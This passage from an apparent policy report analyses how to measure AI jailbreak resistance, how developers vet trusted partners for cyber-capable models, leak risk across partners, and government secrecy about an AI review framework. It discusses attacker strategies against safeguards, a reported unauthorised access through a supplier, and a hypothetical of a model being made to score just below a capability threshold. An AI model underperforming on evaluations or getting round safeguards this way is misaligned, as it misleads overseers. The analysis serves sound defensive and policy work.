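Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of producing a universal jailbreak, independent of the other attempts. The chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* attempts have failed, values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5% look implausible. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

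For 198,000 attempts, the limit is about 1.5 in 100,000. Even at that low rate, an attacker who could automate another 198,000 attempts would expect three successes. The calculation also depends on what counts as an attempt.

| Test | Counted as | Number without a universal jailbreak | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January classifiers | Attempts | 198,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 attempts |
| January classifiers | Hours | 1,736 | One per 580 hours |
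| Fable 5, private bounty | Submissions | 2,000 | One per 670 submissions |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | Hours | 74 | One per 25 hours |

In the last row, testers worked for 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is compatible with finding one every 25 hours on average, or about three working days. To support a claim that experts would need a working month, or about 160 hours, testers of equal skill would have to work for 480 hours without finding one.

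If classifiers stop 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 99.9% block rate lowers that chance to about 10%, but it rises back to about 63% if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

This matters when reading Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June. The figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, a 63% chance of one success matters much less.

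### Why real attackers break both sums

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers learn from each attempt. The January bounty hunters averaged an attempt about every half-minute, so many of the 198,000 attempts were presumably small changes to earlier ones. If they contained only 500 distinct ideas, the upper limit would be 3/500, or 0.6% per idea, which is about 400 times the limit per attempt. Nobody has published the number of distinct ideas, so the true limit is unknown.

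Future attackers are also not a random sample of the people who took part in the test. Some will be more skilled, and some will have methods that did not exist at the time. No number of failed attempts can rule out a new method that works. For example, CNAS reports that in February, a month after Anthropic's result, UK AISI developed the strongest jailbreaking approach yet for models whose weights are secret.

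If a safeguard blocks 99% of the requests it should block, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That estimate can be too high or too low because attempts may not be independent. Someone who sends the same blocked request 100 times may be blocked every time, while an attacker who changes the request after each block can have a much higher chance of success. Once an attacker finds a request that works, the same approach may keep working until the developer fixes it, which would reduce the block rate for that person from 99% towards zero.

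The developer can also respond by banning accounts. If it bans an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker facing a 99% block rate has only about a 10% chance of success per account, again assuming that attempts are independent, and then needs a new account to keep trying. This is a good reason to test the whole set of safeguards, including bans and monitoring, since testing the classifiers alone can make the system look weaker than it is. Excluding automated attacks from a test can also mislead, by making the system look stronger than it is.

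Despite these problems, if several skilled teams work separately with every tool they want and all fail, that is good evidence that a jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find. But the sample size is closer to the number of teams than to the number of prompts they tried. If five teams all fail, the exact 95% upper limit on the chance that another team like them would succeed is 45%. Testing can therefore support a claim such as "most competent teams would need more than a week", but not a claim that the chance that a jailbreak exists is less than one in a million.

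### Which measure should decide?

Officials and developers could judge safeguards by any of five measures, and each can look good while another looks bad.

The block rate is the easiest measure to calculate and to misuse, because a classifier that blocks every request gets a perfect score. In September, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, so that test could no longer distinguish good safeguards from better ones. Block rates are most useful for checking that a fix works against a known attack and that a later update has not undone it.

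The number of hours experts need to find a first universal jailbreak is a better guide than the block rate to how much effort a determined attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Both models could have had block rates near 100% despite that difference. But the number of hours also depends on the experts' skill, tools and luck. The comparison is fair only if the same team, or several equally good teams, attacks both systems with the same tasks.

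Whether it matters that a jailbreak was found quickly depends on the severity of what it lets through. Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The developer's proposed severity scale partly accounts for this by considering capability gain.

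Speed of repair can matter more than the time a jailbreak takes to find. Suppose somebody finds a universal jailbreak after 60 days, the developer takes 30 days to fix it, and this cycle keeps repeating. The model is then open to attack a third of the time. Tripling the finding time to 180 days would lower that to 14%, while cutting the repair time to three days instead would lower it to about 5%. But a developer can repair only what it knows about, and a foreign intelligence service would keep its jailbreak secret. Somebody also has to check the repair, which UK AISI could not do for the final GPT-5.5 safeguards.

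Safeguards that stop misuse also block some harmless requests. The January classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic during a month-long trial, or 50 requests in every 100,000. If only one request in 100,000 were malicious, at least 49 of those 50 refusals would be of harmless requests. Fable 5's launch safeguards were much more intrusive, though Anthropic reported their block rate by session rather than by request. The company has since relaxed some of them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In September Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5. A lower rate of wrongful blocks is an improvement only if attacks have not become easier, so developers should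 publish that rate together with results on how well the safeguards resist attack.

For general release, the most weight should go to how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak and how severe it is, followed by how quickly the developer can fix it. This order changes for trusted partners because the developer has already relaxed the cyber classifiers.

| Measure | General release | Partner with relaxed cyber classifiers |
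|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Checks repairs and updates | Matters for the biology and chemistry classifiers |
| Hours to a universal jailbreak | Main guide to an attacker's costs | Matters for the biology and chemistry classifiers |
| Severity of what gets through | Shows how bad a successful jailbreak would be | Shows what a thief or disloyal employee would gain |
| Speed of repair | Limits how long a known jailbreak works | Speed of cutting off access matters more |
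| Harmless requests blocked | A cost to all customers | The cost that partner access is meant to remove |

The January result is more relevant to a bank using Mythos 5 than to the June dispute about Fable 5, because the bank's model keeps its biology and chemistry classifiers, which guard against the same sort of request as the classifiers tested in January. The evidence is still indirect, because those classifiers were protecting Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model. It also doesn't apply to partners in Anthropic's separate life-sciences programme, which relaxes some of the biology safeguards.

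The cyber red-teaming of Fable 5, which took up most of the public argument, is almost irrelevant to the bank's cyber access. An official deciding on that access would learn more from tests of the model without safeguards, because they measure something close to the capability a thief with a stolen login could use. In September, for example, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 245 of 250 trials of the Firefox test, up from 221 for Mythos 5.

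The number of trusted partners should also depend on how much legitimate work safeguards wrongly block. In June, an organisation that only wanted to find flaws in its own source code had a good argument for access to Mythos 5, because Fable 5 blocked much of that work. Fable 5.1 allows it for everyone. The case for relaxed access is now strongest for organisations that must write exploits or test live systems, which should be a smaller group.

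## Can vetting partners make up for weaker safeguards?

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) shows what customers gain by passing OpenAI's checks. OpenAI gave three versions of the same model a published flaw in widely used web software. The standard version refused to write an exploit. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group after stricter checks, wrote an exploit and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable, so the versions differed mostly in how far OpenAI trusted the user.

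A classifier that blocks exploit-writing stops a thief with a stolen login, a disloyal engineer and a careless contractor alike. Once the developer relaxes it for a partner, the partner has to stop all of them by other means. For that to work, six things would have to be true:

- The developer knows which organisation it is dealing with and who controls it.
- The organisation wants the model for defence, and uses it only on systems it owns or has permission to test.
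- Its logins and devices are hard to steal.
- It knows which employees and suppliers can reach the model, and has checked them.
- Somebody outside the team using the model can see what the team does with it.
- It has to tell the developer quickly when something goes wrong.

A strong measure in one area doesn't make up for a weak one in another. A passport check won't stop a real employee from selling exploits, and even perfect logs won't help stop a theft if nobody reads them until the month after.

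### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of the roughly 150 organisations added in June "could be catastrophic". For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good way to find the organisations with the most to repair, and the first 50 or so partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. But an organisation that millions of people depend on may still protect its passwords poorly. Anthropic wrote that each new member would also have to "meet our security requirements", but did not list them.

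Anthropic opened a verification scheme to Mythos models in October. To qualify for the middle tier, which permits exploit-writing, a company's own testing team must show that the company has a working security programme. It can do this with a current security certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test beforehand. An outside testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. These requirements help check an applicant's purpose as well as its identity, because a criminal group would find it hard to fake records kept by other organisations.

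The lowest tier, Defense Access, is much easier to join. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, accepts individual bug hunters, and sets no default limit on the number of users at an approved organisation. Until 15 December it also accepts ordinary two-step logins, which attackers can often bypass with a fake login page. In exchange, users may confirm that a flaw is real but may not develop exploits.

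Matching the checks to the permission is sensible, but confirming a flaw is similar to exploiting it. Security teams write short demonstrations to confirm that a flaw exists, and in June officials treated such demonstrations as the most worrying part of Amazon's report. If Anthropic's software can't reliably distinguish confirming a flaw from exploiting it, some Defense Access users will be able to do more than the checks on them justify.

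Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its cybersecurity products and the access programme it first called Trusted Access for Cyber. The lower tier is Blue, and the higher tier, Red, is open only to organisations. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the process. An outside company, Persona, verifies that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then makes its own "eligibility and suitability checks". Red members must run all logins through a single company system. For GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval, programs can by default connect only from approved network addresses. This address rule is one of the more valuable rules in either scheme, because someone who steals a program's access key can't use it from their own computer.

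OpenAI has also tightened its requirements as its models have improved. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red members do on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. When deciding on an application, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't explain how it weighs these, so a small utility with good security and little influence on anyone else can't predict whether it will be accepted.

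The table compares the published terms for the tiers that allow exploit-writing with what is public about Glasswing and the government's lists.

| Condition | Glasswing, June | Anthropic's middle tier | OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Government lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known identity | Anthropic picked the members | Business verification | Business verification by Persona | Named organisations; checks not published |
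| Defensive purpose | Judged by the harm an attack on the member would do | Proof of security work; every test authorised | Use case reviewed; only systems the member may test | Not published |
| Secure systems | "Security requirements", not listed | Phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, on the applicant's word | Single login system; approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Not published |
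| Staff and suppliers | Not published | Background checks, on the applicant's word; up to 75 people from a named team | Administrator selects users; no access for third parties | Not published |
| Logged use | 30-day retention from June | 30-day retention, with exemptions | Retained unless OpenAI grants an exemption | Not published |
| Duty to report | Not published | None on the programme page | None on the programme page | Not published |

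Both developers cover identity and logins fairly well but say much less about suppliers. Anthropic tells companies that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access, and OpenAI bars members from passing access on. These rules apply to suppliers who use the model, but not to the many others who could reach a logged-in machine, such as the company that maintains a partner's laptops.

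The missing duty to report matters even more, since the developer can limit the damage from a stolen login only after it learns of the theft. Partners may already have this duty under their contracts, which often require customers to report a compromised account. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, but the company has to suspect a problem before it can ask. A deadline of a few hours for reporting a lost login or a leaked exploit would be easy to add to the published rules.

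Vetting can also go wrong. On its troubleshooting page for Daybreak, OpenAI apologises for a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone who should have failed verification had gained access.

### The government's lists

Lutnick cleared more than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 on 26 June but did not explain, in the passages reporters quoted, how officials had chosen them. By September, companies were also trying to get onto a White House list of "trusted partners", who can use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The administration has not published the terms for joining.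 They may be in the framework it finalised in August, but that is not public either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A government list can draw on intelligence that a developer's checks lack. Officials may know that a company's owner has ties to a hostile state, as they suspected of the South Korean telecommunications firm that Anthropic had admitted. But being on a list doesn't make an organisation's passwords harder to steal, and to protect them it has to know what to install. When Anthropic announced stricter logins for December, every Defense Access member had a reason to upgrade. A company hoping to join the White House list has no such instructions to follow.

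The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. If that includes reporting security incidents promptly, it would fill the largest gap in the developers' schemes. The requirements could also deter banks and hospitals, which had already objected to Anthropic's retention rule on privacy grounds.

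The requirement of a defensive purpose is also harder to apply when the partner is a government agency. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign-policy think tank Chatham House, cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government may have good reasons for such operations, and it has legal authority that a criminal lacks. Still, an exploit written for an attack can leak just as one written for a test can, so "trusted" should not be taken to mean "defensive" for every partner on a government list.

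### Should nationality count?

The US government first applied a nationality test to employees, then to their employers. On 12 June it barred every foreign person, including those working in the United States. The ban covered a Canadian engineer at an American bank but not an American engineer willing to sell exploits. On 26 June Lutnick let foreign employees of listed organisations back in, but every organisation on the list was American.

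Vetting the employer is reasonable on security grounds. American officials can inspect a US company, prosecute its staff and enforce an order to stop using a model, all of which take longer abroad. Some foreign companies also can't refuse their governments' demands. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that firms controlled by authoritarian states such as China can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It adds that such firms had kept using Anthropic's services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

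That argument supports a rule about who controls a partner better than one about where the partner is based. A simple nationality test would admit a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware even if it failed a test of control, and would exclude a Dutch water company owned by Dutch municipalities even though it passed one. Anthropic's October rules came closer to a test of control, because they listed the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access as a ground for refusal. The current version does not state a nationality requirement for applicants. OpenAI limits Daybreak by region, but its troubleshooting page does not name the regions.

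The bar on foreigners also cut off defenders the United States had reasons to help. The June expansion of Glasswing had included organisations in France, Germany, Japan, Australia and other friendly countries, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the same newspaper's report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. Chatham House writes that Anthropic had offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later.

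Chatham House argues that shutting out allies, including their AI safety institutes, weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis, and does nothing to prepare the United States for one. The point about evidence is strong, because much of what outsiders know about Fable 5's safeguards came from British testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the related point that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Shutting out allies can also delay repairs to the industrial software that American factories run on. That software is written in Europe, and usually only its maker has the full source code, so repairs take longer if the maker can't use the model.

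Chatham House also objects that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread. That is true, but it is a weaker objection because delaying the spread can still be useful. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Keeping the model from attackers for most of that time could let defenders fix a great deal, provided they have the model themselves. Excluding hostile intelligence services therefore helps, but excluding NATO is counterproductive because it keeps the model from a defender.

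After the controls ended, allies still had to negotiate for access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July the European Commission was still in talks about Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted countries should be included in the process so that they could apply "similar standards". Common conditions would be harder to agree on than a list of countries, but they would let officials accept or refuse a company based on how well it is run instead of its nationality. Since then, outsiders have seen no consistent practice from the US government. Mythos 5.1 went to US organisations first, while Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as open to vetted organisations through its verification programmes.

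### A leak through a supplier

The best-documented leak so far did not come from a partner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat began using Claude Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it in April. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from another company in the AI supply chain. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its report later that month.

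Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. So unauthorised users gained access to the model, but nobody appears to have taken its weights.

Even the strictest vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented it. The case also suggests that monitoring failed, because the group used the model repeatedly, apparently for about two weeks. Anthropic's wording implies that it learned of this from the press, though it may have known more than it said. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule two months later, so the April incident is poor evidence of how quickly it would detect an intruder now.

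David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people had access across the 40 or so companies then involved, and that each new member made a leak more likely. He also claimed that China must already have broken in, arguing that if an online chat group could do it, a state could. That is possible, but he offered no direct evidence.

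### How the risk grows with the number of partners

If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, then with 100 partners the chance of no leaks that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 63%.

| Partners | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
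| 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

The figure for 100 partners would fall to 10% only if each partner's chance fell to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the true rate, and a few months without a leak would be weak evidence that it is low. If 200 partners went six months without a leak, that would be 100 partner-years. By the calculation used earlier for failed jailbreaks, this would rule out only rates above about 3% a year.

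The best argument for vetting partners is that some are riskier than others. If 90 of the 100 partners each have a 0.2% chance of a leak and the other ten each have an 8% chance, the average is still close to 1%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 64%. Vetting that did nothing except identify and remove those ten would cut that chance to 16%. Unfortunately, those ten may well be the rural hospitals and community banks that the executive order of 2 June was meant to help.

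The risk of a leak depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of organisations. If each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a leak each year, the yearly risk is 0.25% for a partner with 25 users and 18% for one with 2,000. On these assumptions, a company with no user limit and 2,000 users is as likely to cause a leak as 80 partners in Anthropic's top tier combined, so the caps of 25 and 75 users are among the most useful rules in the scheme. The lack of a default cap on Defense Access is a weakness, though a leak there should expose less.

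The least realistic assumption is that partners leak independently of each other. Suppose all 100 partners used the same login software, and the only danger were a 1% yearly chance that someone broke into it. The chance of any leak would be 1% a year, but a break-in would expose all 100 partners at once, so the average would still be one leak a year. Officials who looked only at the chance of at least one leak would think this arrangement much safer, even though it replaced fairly frequent small leaks with a rare leak from all 100 partners. To spot this risk, they would need to ask partners which suppliers they share, and none of the published terms include that question.

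These calculations also treat all leaks as equally harmful, although one that the developer stops quickly may do no harm. The benefits of giving partners access can also be large. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A 63% chance of at least one leak each year could be acceptable if most leaks are brief and each partner fixes a few hundred flaws.

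The risk of leaks becomes much harder to accept at the scale Anthropic foresees. The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If each of 100,000 partners had a 1% chance of a leak each year, we would expect about 1,000 leaks a year, and no realistic amount of vetting would bring that close to zero.

Anthropic proposes to give most of these organisations the model's results without direct access to it, as its scanning product already does. Security companies would build Mythos into their own products, and a hospital using such a product would receive only a suggested repair or an alert. Security companies can also apply to use the model on a client's behalf and hand over only work that their staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

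This suits a small hospital better than having to pass the checks for a trusted partner. It reduces the number of organisations with direct access but makes each one a more attractive target, because a security company's systems may hold details of unrepaired flaws at hundreds of clients. Under the October rules, a company can apply to offer such a product with Defense Access, the tier with the lightest checks. Anthropic reviews each product separately and requires data retention, but a supplier to several hundred hospitals should probably also have to meet the security rules of the higher tiers.

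## Should the criteria and the reasons be public?

A bank that wants to become a trusted partner can read Anthropic's conditions and many of OpenAI's, but not the government's. The administration has withheld its test of a model's hacking ability, the framework it finished in August and its reasons for individual decisions. These three items have different legal standing, and a good argument for withholding one may not justify withholding another.

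### What officials have withheld, and from whom

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark and its threshold, though officials may share them with developers and researchers. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. In August, a White House official told Axios that the fact that documents are unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

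A small group of companies learned the framework's contents at a White House briefing on 4 August. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Both terms reportedly help determine which models the framework covers. If that is right, even the companies at the briefing don't know exactly what the rules mean, and publishing them would tell everyone else less than they hope.

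Officials have published even less about their reasons for individual decisions, such as Lutnick's in June.

### Who asked, and what they were told

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask who decides, by what standard, and how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which was the point in dispute in June. They asked about changes that officials informally request from a developer, and how officials record those requests. The senators gave the administration 30 days to respond and offered to accept a classified annex. No reply appears to be public.

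The next day officials told the invited companies that they would not release the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that they also planned a public event to promote it. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework but insisted on seeing its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". A month later, two Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI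 framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and outsiders can't tell whether their comments changed it.

The most persistent request has come from Protect Democracy, a non-profit, which asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal documents unless an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

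The government sent 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle.

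On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal letter. The index describes each record without revealing its contents.

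| Record | Date | Pages | Official grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners were cleared for a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

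Officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption they cited applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Somebody may have classified the framework since, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Officials also said they could not separate out any part that was safe to release, a strong claim about a seven-page document that they had shown to companies and planned to promote.

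According to the index, the names of the "cleared" partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them, at least for covered models. In July, a White House official had said that companies alone decided the scope of their releases.

No court appears to have ruled on the refusal by early December. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the result might not explain why any particular partner was accepted or rejected, because none of the four subjects covers those reasons.

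### The case for secrecy

The administration has hardly argued for secrecy in public, beyond listing exemptions. But there are good reasons for keeping some of this material confidential.

One reason to keep the tests secret is that developers could game them. Suppose a model becomes "covered" if it solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail a few, submit a version that scored 58 and restore the missing skills later. Even if every developer were honest, future models would learn published answers from the internet, and their scores would no longer measure skill. The tasks may also resemble real weaknesses in government networks, and publishing them could reveal those weaknesses to foreign intelligence services.

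This argument is a much stronger reason to keep the tasks secret than to keep the threshold of 60 secret. A developer that can't run the test doesn't know whether its model would score 58 or 85, so knowing the threshold helps it very little. Developers are also best placed to game the test, and the order allows officials to share the assessments with them, so hiding the threshold from a university or a newspaper does nothing to prevent gaming by developers.

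Attackers could also use a published weakness. If testers found a prompt that unlocked exploit-writing in Fable 5 and an agency published it, thousands of people could try it before Anthropic fixed the problem. A report that a named electricity company took three weeks to notice a stolen login would be just as useful to attackers. They could even use a list of partners to choose whose staff to target, though some partners, including Mozilla, have announced their access themselves.

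The government's other reason for keeping the partners' names secret is commercial. Anthropic may not want OpenAI to see its customer list. That is a fair concern, but it has little to do with security. A developer and its customer could agree to disclose their relationship, and officials could ask them to.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar cases alike. For example, they can't tell whether officials had a good reason to clear far more organisations for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 on the same day. Protect Democracy argues that the administration has not earned the benefit of the doubt, because it has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies before. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism.

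Publishing reasons would make it harder to favour a company repeatedly, because its rivals could compare the reasons they were given, though an official could still write a respectable reason for a bad decision. Some of this checking could also happen in private, since Congress can see documents that the public cannot, as the five senators' offer of a classified annex shows. The coalition adds that legislators need the framework while they are writing their own rules for frontier AI. This seems right, because it would be odd to replace a review process without knowing how it works.

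Large developers also have an advantage over small ones. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The coalition is concerned that this entrenches the biggest labs, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). A company building its first frontier model can't tell whether to plan for a 30-day review or what security it would need during one. Semafor reports that companies that officials did not brief may decline to take part in the scheme because they know too little about it. That would leave the government with less information about new models.

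The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, and its effect on their developers is less clear. Nolan reports that some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily and fear losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved". Officials could remove much of the unfairness without publishing anything, by giving the framework to any developer that asked, on the same terms as the invited companies.

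That would not help partners and allies. A hospital that relies on a restricted model needs to know what would end its access and how much notice it would get. Axios reported in August that allied governments don't know whether they can qualify as trusted partners. The senators warned that customers would respond to the uncertainty by choosing Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June controls. The rise is weak evidence that customers switched, since share prices reflect what investors expect and can rise for many reasons. But the senators' point that customers plan around uncertainty doesn't depend on the share price.

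### Four things that could be published separately

It helps to consider separately whether to publish the standard a safeguard must meet, the method of testing it, the test result and the reasons for the final decision. Both sides tend instead to argue about "the framework" as though officials must release all of it or none. The table considers each part for an imaginary electricity company that wants Mythos 5.

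| What could be published | Example | Does security justify withholding it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company must be able to cut off a stolen login within an hour | Rarely |
| Test method | The fake emails and software that testers use to steal a login | Yes for the details, no for an outline |
| Result | Testers got in twice in ten attempts and kept access for 40 minutes | Until the company has fixed the weakness |
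| Reasons | The expected repairs outweigh the risk from a break-in that short | Only where they reveal intelligence or an unfixed weakness |

Publishing the one-hour rule lets utilities know what to install without teaching thieves anything new, since they already know to work quickly. The capability standard is more sensitive because it is tied to a secret test, but officials could still describe it in words. OpenAI has published a description of its "Critical" cyber threshold without revealing the tasks it uses to measure it.

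For the test method, officials could publish the number of testers, their skill level, the hours they spent and the tools they were allowed to use. These facts determine how much can be concluded from a result. The bounty programmes, for example, barred automated attacks, which limits what their results can establish. Publishing these facts would not reveal how to repeat a successful attack.

Results need more care, since attackers who learn that a jailbreak exists also learn that it is worth looking for one. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 became public without the prompt. A sensible rule would delay publication until the developer had fixed the flaw or a set deadline had passed, whichever came first.

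Lutnick could have published the reasons for his June decisions with very little risk, including why the safeguards were enough for listed organisations but not for the public. If he had refused a company because of intelligence about its owners, he could have written "concerns about ownership" and given the details to a congressional committee.

Security is therefore a good reason to withhold the benchmark and parts of the messages about partners. It probably doesn't justify withholding all seven pages of the framework, although outsiders can't be sure without reading them. The coalition's request is mostly compatible with this division, except for its demand for "operational details", which could include the parts of a test that attackers would want.

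### How regulators of banks and cloud services divide it

Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. American bank regulators publish the rules on how much capital a bank must hold, and they normally publish formal orders against banks. They keep examiners' reports on individual banks confidential, partly because news of a bad report could start a run.

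Banking also shows that a regulator with good reason to hide its test method, such as the risk of gaming, can still publish the results. The Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It has long published the hypothetical recession and each bank's result, but for years it withheld the full models used to calculate losses, partly for fear that banks would arrange their portfolios to suit the models. Banks complained that they could not plan, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models as well.

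The federal programme for approving cloud services, which Liu used as a model for outside assessment of AI, is closer to the case of trusted partners. It publishes the security measures it requires and a list of the services that have passed. Government agencies that want to use a service receive its detailed assessment, including any weaknesses the supplier has yet to fix. Publishing the required measures has not made the programme pointless, because a supplier that knows the rule about secure logins still has to provide them.

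Neither regime dealt with a product that changes every few months, so officials would have to revise a published AI standard more often.

### What the January standards could add

Minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House Accord, but it is not clear whether they will be published. If they are, the public could learn who inside a company must approve a release, what testing must come first and who can exempt a customer from record-keeping. The standards could also set a deadline for reporting a stolen login, which the developers' public programme pages lack, so that auditors would have something definite to check.

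These rules would apply to companies, so they would probably not cover the government's own threshold, its criteria for choosing partners or its reasons for restricting a model. The auditors' findings could also stay private unless the standards require publishing at least a summary. A company could meet every minimum control and still have safeguards too weak for a particular partner.
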